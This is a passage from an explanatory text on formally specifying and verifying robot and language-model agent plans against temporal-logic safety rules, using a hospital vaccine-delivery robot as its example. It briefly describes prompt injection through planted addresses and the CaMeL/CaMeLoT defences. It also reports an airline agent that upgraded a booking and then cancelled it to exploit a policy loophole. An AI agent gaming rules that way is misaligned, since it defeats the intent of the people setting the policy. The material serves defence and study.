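Enclosures, dL proofs and abstractions all depend on the model's premises, which can stop holding after the proof is finished, for example if the room gets warmer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates monitors that compare the running system with the model. Monitoring the rule itself, T ≤ 8, would be too late, because the vaccines would already be too warm when the monitor reported a violation.

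ModelPlex checks whether the model has a run from the previous reading to the present one. In dL this check is a diamond formula, but evaluating it directly could mean solving differential equations while the robot waits. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover beforehand to derive a condition that needs only arithmetic on the two readings. Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m, whose controller sets the inflow f at least once every ε seconds. The controller must choose f ≤ (m − x)/ε so that the tank can't overflow before the next decision.

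ModelPlex produces monitors for different moments in the control cycle:

| Monitor | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Did the last change fit the model? | The new level equals the old level plus inflow times elapsed time. |
| Controller monitor | Does the model permit the controller's choice? | The chosen f is at most (m − x)/ε. |
| Prediction monitor | Is the choice safe even if the system deviates from the model by a bounded amount? | The level stays below m even with some extra inflow. |

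If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback action that has its own safety proof. The controller monitor checks only the controller's choice, not how the controller made it, so the controller can be unverified software, even a neural network.

Suppose the robot reads the drawer's thermometer every 5 seconds, and the drawer is at 5 °C when it opens. The model predicts 5.7 °C after 5 seconds, but in a 30 °C room the thermometer reads 6.2 °C. A model monitor with a tolerance of 0.2 °C would detect the mismatch and start shutting the drawer long before it reaches 8 °C.

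Whether the fallback always comes in time depends on how wrong the model can be. If the room is never above 25 °C, a drawer at 5 °C or more warms by at most 0.2 °C per second. The next reading comes after 5 seconds and shutting the drawer takes up to 2.5, so the robot can safely wait if the current reading is at most 8 − 7.5 × 0.2 = 6.5 °C. If the room may reach 40 °C, the threshold falls to about 5.4 °C. If the drawer is opened at 5 °C in an ordinary 20 °C room, the robot would start shutting it after 15 seconds with the 6.5 °C threshold, but after only 5 seconds with the 5.4 °C threshold, which may leave the nurse too little time to take the vaccines. If the deviation has no limit, no threshold is safe. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee therefore assumes both a bounded deviation and a maximum time between checks.

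## Whether the formula says what was meant

Neither a monitor nor a proof can detect that the hospital wrote down the wrong rule, although a monitor can detect that a room is warmer than the model assumes. The formula may not express the intended rule, its propositions may be badly defined, or the rule itself may omit something important.

| Error | What the engineer wrote | What passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
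| Wrong formula | F(badged ∧ F open), for "a nurse badges in and then the drawer opens" | Plan B, because the drawer is still open when the nurse badges in |
| Badly defined proposition | ¬open W badged, where "open" means fully extended | A drawer that stands half open all morning |
| Omission | ¬open W badged, with accurate labels | A nurse badges in and receives another ward's vaccines |

A logician can find the first error by reading the formula, but finding the second requires knowing how the drawer's switch works, and finding the third requires knowing the ward. Some omissions cannot be fixed in the chosen logic, as with several of the properties on Wayne's list.

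### Rules that hold because nothing happens

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the 30-second rule, G(open → F[0,30] closed), holds on every trace in which the drawer never opens. Logicians say that the formula then holds *vacuously*. This is correct for a robot that spent the day at its dock. But if the drawer's controller logs the event as "drawer-open" while the formula refers to "open", the trigger never occurs, and the rule passes however long the drawer stays open.

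A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with something stronger and checks the new formula against the model. Here the checker tests G(open → false), which means that the drawer never opens. If the model satisfies that too, the original formula held regardless of the deadline. The hospital knows that its robot opens the drawer every day, so this result points to the misnamed event.

The check finds only this kind of error. It misses the wrong formula in the table, F(badged ∧ F open), which is not vacuous on Plan B because replacing either proposition with *false* makes the formula fail.

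### How well people write and read formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which revealed the questions that caused the most trouble. The later rounds used the best of these questions with 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

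| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an *always*. Without it, the 30-second rule becomes open → F[0,30] closed, which applies only to the first moment of the trace. The drawer is shut at that moment, so the formula is vacuously true. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought that *until* does not require its second part ever to happen. They would have read ¬open U badged as the weaker badge rule.

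Some researchers and students also assumed that *eventually* refers to the first time something happens. For "the drawer is open at exactly one step", they would write F(open ∧ X G ¬open). A drawer that is open at five steps also satisfies this formula, because the part inside F holds at the last of them.

The participants had no tool for testing their answers. A model checker would have exposed some of the mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it finds no counterexample if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

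Reviewing a finished specification is harder than translating it, because the reviewer has to consider every trace it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave this task to 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a grid version of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

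Participants got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

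Replacing the formulas with indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, so the symbols were not the main problem. The task was new to all participants and a mistake cost them less than a dollar, so professional reviewers may do better. Still, the direction of the errors is worrying for safety reviews. Asking a reviewer to find an unacceptable trace that satisfies the formula is probably better than asking whether the formula looks right.

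### Patterns and example traces

One way to avoid mistakes is to write fewer formulas from scratch. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of *specification patterns*, which are templates for recurring requirements. *PsALM*, by Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, describes a similar catalogue for robot missions and a tool that turns structured English into LTL or CTL. The patterns covered 1,154 of 1,251 specifications from existing robot development environments.

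Their pattern for visiting places in strict order shows what a template adds. For "badged" followed by "open", it gives

F(badged ∧ F open) ∧ (¬open U badged) ∧ (¬badged U (badged ∧ X(¬badged U open))).

The first part is the wrong formula from the table at the start of this section. The second part rejects Plan B. The third forbids a second badge before the drawer opens. If "badged" stays true once it is true, as in the robot's model, a robot that pauses for one step between the badge and the opening breaks this rule. The pattern works if "badged" is true only at the moment the nurse badges in. The engineer must also want delivery to be compulsory, because the robot violates the formula if no nurse comes.

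Another remedy is to ask about traces instead of formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that shows a user one trace at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees, so the method can start with millions of candidates. Here is how it could work with three candidates for the badge rule:

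| Trace | ¬open W badged | ¬open U badged | F(badged ∧ F open) | Acceptable to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | violated | violated | satisfied | no |
| Nobody comes, and the robot drives home with its drawer shut | satisfied | violated | violated | yes |
| One nurse badges in, and the drawer opens again an hour later for someone else | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | no |

The first two answers leave only ¬open W badged. The third rules that out too, so the program needs more formulas to choose from, including one that requires a new swipe for each opening.

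This method suits people who know the ward but not temporal logic. But users can judge only what the trace shows, and it would show someone using a stolen card as "badged".

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate an ordinary sentence into a formula, and the result nearly always has valid syntax. How often it has the right meaning depends heavily on the task and the model.

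*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are correct on one benchmark. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher is for the largest Gemma 2 model after training on the task.

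The models had to write a whole planning problem, including its starting state and goal. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but in about 70% of cases the planner would have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. Many of the errors were less serious than this suggests, because the models kept adding object types that the planning domain did not use.

Newer models do much better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave models the domain and objects and asked only for the goal. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, half of which the domain could not express. Six models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were right on 92% to 96% of them. Each model wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 requests it should have refused. For a safety rule this is the worse mistake,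 because the user gets a specification that omits part of the request without warning. Both PDDL studies covered only goals about the final state, not rules about the order of events.

Several studies test translation from natural language into linear temporal logic (LTL). Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas and had language models describe them in varied English, producing 5,900 pairs of formulas and descriptions. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used 15 requirements from real software documents. *LTLGuard* (2026) and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describe systems that force a model's output to follow LTL's grammar.

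| Study | Translator | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, whole PDDL problems | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Balyo and colleagues, PDDL goals | six models from 2025 | over 99% | 92–96% |
| *LTLGuard*, LTL | Mistral-7B with grammar constraints | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL*, LTL | its own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues, LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 67.7% |
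| Newcomb and Ochoa, LTL | GPT 5.2, first attempt | over 99% | 83% |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current accuracy is probably higher. The results in the rows also come from different test sentences, so they can't be used to rank the translators.

Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as formulas become more complex, while sentence length matters less. Their random formulas can be far more convoluted than any a hospital would write. But Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was only 48.4% when the propositions stood for coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, instead of abstract names. Some errors also came from faulty English. Reviewers inspected the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases.

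The mistakes that Newcomb and Ochoa recorded match the three kinds of error. In 450 formulas from six models, they counted 23 cases in which a formula could be true of a system that breaks the requirement, 29 badly formulated propositions and 32 omissions, but only two cases of invalid syntax. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of first attempts were right, because the models tended to write that the override is permitted when neither condition holds, which forbids nothing when one does. The same mistake with the drawer is

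G(badged → unlocked),

which is true of a drawer that is unlocked all day. The intended rule is G(unlocked → badged).

Automatic sanity checks catch few of these errors. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. At least two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were therefore wrong.

Translation into STL can go wrong in more ways. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most work on translation deals with true-or-false propositions, whereas STL also needs numerical thresholds, physical units and consistent time scales. If a nurse says "don't let the vaccines get warm", the translator has to find out that the limit is 8 °C. If the trace has ten readings per second, "half a minute" becomes 300 steps.

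Bayat and colleagues let the user approve each formula before the system acts on it. Fixed grammar rules, rather than a language model, translate the formula back into English, so the description at least matches the formula. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, people made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which supports this approach. But participants in the capture-the-flag study missed unwanted consequences even when the specification was in English, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a complicated formula says what they meant.

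### Who decides what is true

A correct formula still depends on its labels. The card system determines whether "badged" is true. Whether a nurse is "authorised" depends on the staff records, and someone whose contract ended yesterday stays authorised until a clerk updates the records. No sensor detects "harm", so someone must choose a measurable substitute, such as "above 8 °C for ten minutes", and every substitute misses some harms. If the hospital does not make these choices, the programmer who writes the labelling makes them.

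*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) measures what happens when labels come from a learned system. In a simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell was off limits until the cube had visited a checkpoint without breaking the rules, and a coloured sign showed whether permission had been granted. A neural network predicted the result of each possible action. Small classifiers extracted facts from the prediction, such as the cube's position and the sign's colour, and a legal reasoner used them to remove illegal actions from the plan. The reasoner used a logic of obligations and exceptions rather than a temporal logic, but it depended on labels in the same way a temporal logic checker does.

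Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) reports that the robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 trials, about 5.9 times as often as a robot without the reasoner. With the reasoner, the robot moved the cube into the centre cell 7.4% of the time when this was possible but forbidden and 53.5% of the time when it was permitted. The reasoner could not prevent violations when the network or the classifiers gave it false facts.

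A second problem arose even with correct facts, because the planner needs an exact geometric constraint and a single law can be faithfully translated into several. For example, the cube could count as inside a cell when its midpoint crosses the line or as soon as any corner does. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* reports that the choice of translation drastically changed the compliance rate.

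If the drawer's switch gives one reading per second and 0.1% of its readings are wrong, an eight-hour shift contains about 29 wrong readings. If the errors are independent, most of them cause false alarms, since hiding a 30-second opening would take 30 wrong readings in a row, but a stuck switch does produce such a run.

An engineer can allow for uncertain sensor readings by making the labels pessimistic. For the badge rule, the drawer counts as open unless the switch confirms that it is shut, and a nurse counts as badged in only if the reader confirms the card. If the trace satisfies ¬open W badged with these labels, it also satisfies the formula with the true ones, provided that the sensors' confirmations are correct. Pessimistic labels do cause more false alarms. In the robot-arm experiment, accounting for uncertainty in perception also improved compliance.

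### When proofs become cheap

In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus argued in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has moved the bottleneck in formal verification from finding proofs to writing specifications and models. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write formal models of a software library. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but they give good examples.

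In one case, a model asked to write a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, returned essentially the published description of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In another, a program translated the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45) into the proof language Lean. The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim became vacuously true and could be proved. A deadline for closing a drawer after it opens is also vacuously met if the drawer never opens.

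The results of Bayat and colleagues also support the argument, since most failures occurred during translation. Their software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated robot tasks it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

For simple rules, though, the hard part is still what it always was, deciding what the rule should say. A model checker needs to visit at most 24 states to check the badge rule. For hybrid systems, finding a strong enough invariant can be very difficult, and AI may make that much easier. But undecidable problems will remain undecidable, and exhaustively searching a model with trillions of states will still take a lot of computation.

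An unreviewed specification can also help find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each one in the code itself, but it is much less useful for showing that no bugs remain.

When proofs take little effort, a team can also use them to check the specification, by listing the consequences it expects and having an AI system try to prove each one. For example, the specification should accept Plan A, reject Plan B and reject a plan in which the robot never leaves the pharmacy even though a nurse is waiting. The badge rule fails the last test, so it needs to be paired with a rule about delivery. This method checks only the consequences that the team thinks to list.

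## Checking a plan that a model has written

Once the hospital has rules it trusts, it can let a language model write the robot's plans, and the hospital can check each plan against them before the robot moves. The check covers only the plan, so it works the same way however the model produced the plan.

### From text to verdict

For a plain list of actions, the procedure has five steps:

1. Parse the text into actions, and reject it if it contains an action or object that the domain model lacks.
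2. Simulate the actions in the domain model, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects.
3. Label every state of the resulting trace.
4. Run the automaton for each rule over the labels.
5. If a rule fails, return the part of the trace that breaks it as a counterexample, so that the language model can repair the plan.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, apply such checks to PDDL3 problems in a fixed order, and the first failed check determines the verdict. Here is how their verifier would sort five answers to a request for a vaccine delivery:

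| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Take the vaccines to the nurse, please." | format error |
| drive to ward, hand over | precondition violation (the drawer is shut) |
| Plan B | safety violation |
| drive to ward, drive to dock | goal failure |
| Plan A | success |

The verifier can miss a safety violation when a plan fails partway through, because it tests safety rules only on complete traces. In "drive to ward, open drawer, hand over", the drawer opens before anyone has badged in, and the handover then fails because it needs a badge. The verifier reports only the handover's precondition violation. Running the automaton during the simulation would catch the open drawer one step before the handover fails.

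Simulating and checking a list of actions takes time proportional to its length, but finding a plan can take far longer, which is one reason to use a language model. Once it has a domain model and formal rules, the hospital could also use TCORE to compile the rules away and have a classical planner write a plan that obeys them. Xu and colleagues argue that the search space of classical planners can grow exponentially with the number of objects and the length of the plan, and that these planners need rigid formal input, whereas a language model accepts a request in ordinary English.

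### When the plan is a program

If the nurse may not come, a fixed list of actions isn't enough, and the robot needs something like this:

```
if wait_for_badge():
    open_drawer()
    hand_over()
    shut_drawer()
drive_to_dock()
```

A program with one two-way branch is, strictly speaking, a policy, but most of the literature calls it a plan. It has two possible traces. A program with ten independent two-way branches has 1,024, and a loop can produce infinitely many. Simulating one trace gives little information about the others, so the checker has to turn the program into a state graph and model-check the graph. *Agentproof* (2026) does this for the workflow graphs of software agents. It extracts the graph from the source code and checks only properties that don't depend on the text the language model produces.

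Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, show what testing can miss. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs for robots, and checked one of them against the rule

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive).

The program for a right turn stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. In the counterexample, a second pedestrian arrived after the stop. Another program asked people in a lounge to load a backpack onto the robot. The rule allowed this request only while both a person and the backpack were in the room, but if the first person said no and took the backpack away, the program still asked the next person for it. The model checker found both cases because its model of the surroundings allows any combination of observations to follow any other.

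### When the language model also writes the formal model

Yang and colleagues used a fixed algorithm to turn programs into automata. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model do the translation instead. Their problems came from PlanBench, a benchmark for planning with language models, and each included a candidate plan in English. GPT-5 or GPT-4o translated the plan into a model for the model checker NuSMV and the goal into an LTL formula, and NuSMV checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, they also asked both language models directly whether each plan was valid.

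| | GPT-5 with NuSMV | GPT-5 alone | GPT-4o with NuSMV | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 6.87% | 0% | 34.61% | 0% |
| Accuracy on decided cases | 95.89% | 99.59% | 52.06% | 80.37% |
| Accepted plans that were valid | 99.44% | 99.65% | 59.19% | 97.00% |
| Valid plans accepted | 93.34% | 99.65% | 45.54% | 67.99% |

GPT-5 with NuSMV gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans if the undecided cases count as failures. It took three times as long as GPT-5 alone. It rejected valid plans far more often than it accepted invalid ones, so most of its mistakes would not lead anyone to carry out an invalid plan.

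Formal checking therefore made both language models less accurate on this task. NuSMV decides exactly whether a formula holds in the model it receives, so the errors probably come from the translation. Writing out every variable, precondition and effect gives a language model many more chances to make a mistake than answering yes or no.

The result doesn't show that asking a language model is more accurate than formal checking in general. PlanBench's problems come from formal planning domains, so a validator can check plans against the original domain files without translation. The study tested no safety rules, only the property F goal, which both Plan A and Plan B satisfy. It also checked validity only partly, because the NuSMV models treat preconditions as guards on updates. An impossible action may therefore have no effect, and the plan can still pass if the goal doesn't depend on that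 action.

A person can at least inspect a formal model, which isn't possible with a bare "valid". That inspection is needed because Ramani and colleagues found cases where the formal model GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. Stronger language models have since superseded GPT-5 and probably translate plans better. But GPT-5 alone was already almost perfect on this benchmark, so a useful repeat would need harder plans and real safety rules.

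### Model-checking a Python plan

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using ordinary code to translate plans. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email. In CaMeL, one language model writes a program in restricted Python from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return data. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call as it happens. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before the first call.

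It parses the program into a syntax tree and turns the tree into a finite-state machine. Labels record which tool the program is calling, which tools it has already called and where each argument came from. The model checker nuXmv then tests the rules, which are in CTL. Suppose a program reads a message channel, has the second language model extract Bob's address from it and sends a message to that address. It violates

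AG(send message → recipient trusted),

because an attacker could have planted the address. CaMeLoT turns nuXmv's counterexample into English and asks the first language model for a new program.

The state machine leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so the checker assumes that any branch may run. Suppose the robot also carries a locked box for opioids, which must not open before a second nurse has badged in:

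```
if opioids: wait_for_second_badge()
drive_to_ward()
if opioids: open_locked_box()
```

A real run executes both conditional lines or neither. The state machine also has a path that skips the first line and executes the second, so CaMeLoT would reject this safe program. As with the stranded robot, the extra paths can also make an EF formula pass when it should fail. CaMeLoT uses an EF formula, for example, to state that changing a password remains possible after the agent has looked at recent transactions.

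Nikolaou and colleagues first compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 office and banking tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the programs. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts known only at run time. On 22 tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75. None of the tasks contained an attack, so these results don't measure how well either system protects against one.

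In a second test, an agent handled security alerts. The researchers took one safe plan and broke it in seven ways, for instance by isolating a computer without approval or by opening a ticket and never closing it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That comparison is lopsided by design, because the rules were chosen to need temporal logic. One of them also uses *until* where *weak until* would fit better:

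A[¬isolate U host confirmed].

It therefore rejects a plan that recognises a false alarm and stops without isolating anything.

### Proving a plan with Dafny

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, keep the branch conditions and reason about data as well. A language model writes the plan as a graph whose arrows carry tool calls and conditions. Each tool has a *contract*, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. Soteria, their system, works out what is known about every variable at each point in the plan, and the program verifier Dafny then tries to prove three things:

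- **Contracts:** every call meets its tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** the plan can't get stuck. A plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old fails, because neither covers exactly 24.
- **Policy:** every path obeys the rules about the order of calls and their data.

Under one rule, an airline agent can cancel a reservation only after checking that no flight on that reservation has been flown. Dafny rejects a plan that looks up the reservation, checks its age and cancels it, because the plan never checks the flights. These rules can compare the arguments of different calls, so they could also catch the nurse who badges in and receives another ward's vaccines. In LTL, the engineer would need separate propositions for each ward.

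If no fully verified plan appears within eight retries, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. A monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule during execution. He and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 50 airline tasks, where success means finishing the task without a violation:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
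|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented few violations. The proof applies to the plan, but in these tests a language model chose the actual calls using the plan as a guide, and could depart from it. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan.

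Across 207 tasks and four language models, the full system had no violations. This result is less surprising because the evaluation counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, and the researchers corrected and added some formulas while auditing the results. The gains in success rate are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks, against 56% for the best alternative. The advantage is less certain with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs with only three retries each, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

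| | CaMeLoT | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rules cover | order of calls, origin of data | order of calls, their arguments and results |
| Branch conditions | ignored | kept |
| Loops | any number of rounds | plans with cycles rejected |
| Tools | black boxes | contracts, assumed to be correct |
| What runs afterwards | the program that passed | a language model guided by the plan |

CaMeLoT's proofs are less detailed than Soteria's, but they apply to the program that CaMeL then runs. Soteria's proofs by themselves cover only executions that follow the plan.

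### Rules from users

Users often have preferences as well as strict rules for a plan. *VeriPlan* (2025) let them fill in templates for temporal rules, give each rule a number for its flexibility and have a model checker test a language model's plan. Users found the numbers hard to choose, so *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with two categories, hard and soft. A user planning a family holiday might make "the children wear flotation devices in the water" a hard rule and "keep a relaxed pace" a soft one. U-Define translates hard rules into LTL and checks them with a model checker, while a language model rates each plan on the soft rules from one to five stars.

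Twelve people tried four versions of the system. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard rules. Their ratings of the full version and the version with only soft rules didn't differ significantly, but they needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full version. The study measured opinions and corrections, so it doesn't show whether the final plans broke fewer rules.

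Calling a rule "hard" also raised expectations that the system couldn't always meet. Language models translate both the rule and the plan, and a mistake in either one can hide a violation. In one case, U-Define recorded the step "dice tomatoes" as preparation instead of chopping, so a rule about chopping would have missed it. Half the participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or overlooked a violation, and one called this a "deal breaker". Each check also took about three minutes, which discouraged people from revising their hard rules. Lee and colleagues also tested U-Define with six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, who relied mainly on hard rules because their work is full of budgets, deadlines and regulations.

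### Counterexamples for repair and training

A counterexample shows the language model where its plan went wrong. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), which checks plans against STL rules, found that replanning works better with informative diagnostics. The model also doesn't have to rewrite the whole plan. When actions failed during execution, *SAGE* (2026) regenerated only the rest of the failed subgoal. This worked as reliably as generating a completely new plan and took 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model.

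Some repairs need no language model. If a robot can't grasp an object because it is too far away, *GAVEL* (2026) inserts a movement, and if the object is in a closed container, it inserts an action to open it. But a repair method that checks only preconditions can introduce a safety violation. If a plan waits for a badge only after the handover, the method might insert "open drawer" before the handover and leave the wait for the badge where it is. So the checker has to test every rule again after each repair.

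A planner may also avoid the counterexample in a way nobody wanted. In one of the airline tasks, an agent without Soteria upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, apparently because the policy allows business-class reservations to be cancelled.

Verdicts can also help train the language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) found that training on such feedback increased compliance with all five of its rules. A year later, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 driving programs that had passed model checking. Nearly all its new driving programs then satisfied the rules, although putting a single example in the prompt worked equally well. Training only on programs that passed discards the failed ones, along with any information about how close they came to passing.

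Later systems also train on failed plans. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *SLoSa*, a study by the same group, turn verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning. In *SLoSa*, a format error scores −1, a precondition violation −0.9 to −0.7, a safety violation −0.6 to −0.4, a goal failure −0.3 to −0.1 and a success 1. Within each range, a plan scores higher if it gets closer to the goal. A plan that fails at its first step scores lower than one that leaves the vaccines unguarded, so the scores don't rank plans by harm.

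Xu and colleagues also make sure that each training rule matters by keeping a problem only if the rule forbids the plan that a classical planner first found and some other plan still works. After training, language models small enough to run on a robot's own computer produced successful plans in 70.5% to 76.0% of cases. The rest failed, so training reduces the number of repairs, but the plans still need to be checked.

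### Long plans and wrong domain models

A long list of actions is easy to check but hard to write correctly. If a language model gets each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-action plan is entirely right only 37% of the time.

Long branching plans are also harder to verify. Soteria's planner therefore assembles them from sub-plans that Dafny has already verified, and the proof of the larger plan uses only the sub-plans' contracts. This cut the median plan from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed within eight retries rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

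Yang and colleagues state a theorem that a sequence of plans satisfies a safety property if each plan satisfies it and the step from one plan to the next can't break it. This works for the pedestrian rule, which only links each state to the next, but fails for rules that also depend on earlier states. For example, two plans that each open the drawer once, halfway through, both satisfy the rule that the drawer opens at most once. Run one after the other, they open it twice, even though nothing happens between them. The fix is to start checking the second plan from the automaton state that the first one ended in.

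No check of this kind can detect that the domain model is wrong. If waiting for a badge always succeeds in the model, Plan A passes, even though the robot has no instructions for what to do when the reader refuses a nurse's card. Soteria limits the damage by stopping if a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, but by then the tool has already acted. Dantas and colleagues surveyed the field and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the rules and the usefulness of the agent. They gave their lowest rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims.

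If the domain model includes a refused card as a second outcome, the planner has to write a branch for it. The checker can then prove that the drawer stays shut on that branch, but it can't calculate how often the patient will go without the vaccine unless the model also includes probabilities.

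## Checking the policy in a model of its environment

To calculate how often a patient will go without the vaccine, the hospital needs to know how likely each event is and what the robot will do in every situation. A learned policy does not come with a list of its choices, but if the MDP is finite, a program can make one by running the policy on every state and recording the action it picks.

### Building the induced Markov chain

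Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which researchers call the *induced* chain. If the policy picks action π(s) in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with the probability that the MDP gives for s′ after that action. The tool COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced for policies trained by reinforcement learning, builds the chain as follows:

1. Start in the MDP's initial state.
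2. Give the state to the policy and record its action.
3. Add every state that the action can lead to, with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until there are none left.
5. Pass the chain to Storm, which checks a PCTL formula on it.

This method needs only the policy's output, so the size and design of the neural network don't matter. It also leaves out states that the policy never reaches. In one task, a taxi has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. The full MDP has 8,576 states, but the chain for a trained policy had 252. A check with Storm showed that this policy never ran out of fuel.

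The saving is sometimes smaller. In a task about avoiding two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, the chain had a million states, almost as many as the MDP, but only a quarter of the MDP's 119 million transitions. This reduction let Storm check the chain, although it had run out of memory on the MDP. On a 12-by-12 grid, Storm could not check the chain either.

A policy can be optimal in the model and still have a weakness. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses an MDP built from about 17,000 patient records, in which the actions are doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The trained policy reached the highest survival probability possible in the model. Gross then removed the policy's inputs one at a time and measured how its behaviour changed. The policy depended mostly on earlier doses rather than on how the patient's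 condition was developing, so it may do badly with patients unlike those in the records.

### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied the same method to language models. An encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the language model f replies with text, and a parser O extracts an action:

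π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

If the parser finds no valid action, it can use a default action. The result of the check applies to all three parts together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs to be checked separately.

In the Frozen Lake task, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice with four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The prompt contains these rules, the agent's position and an instruction to name one action. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. They fixed the models' random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer.

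| Probability of | Trained policy | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| running out of fuel (taxi) | 0 | 0 for two, 1 for three |
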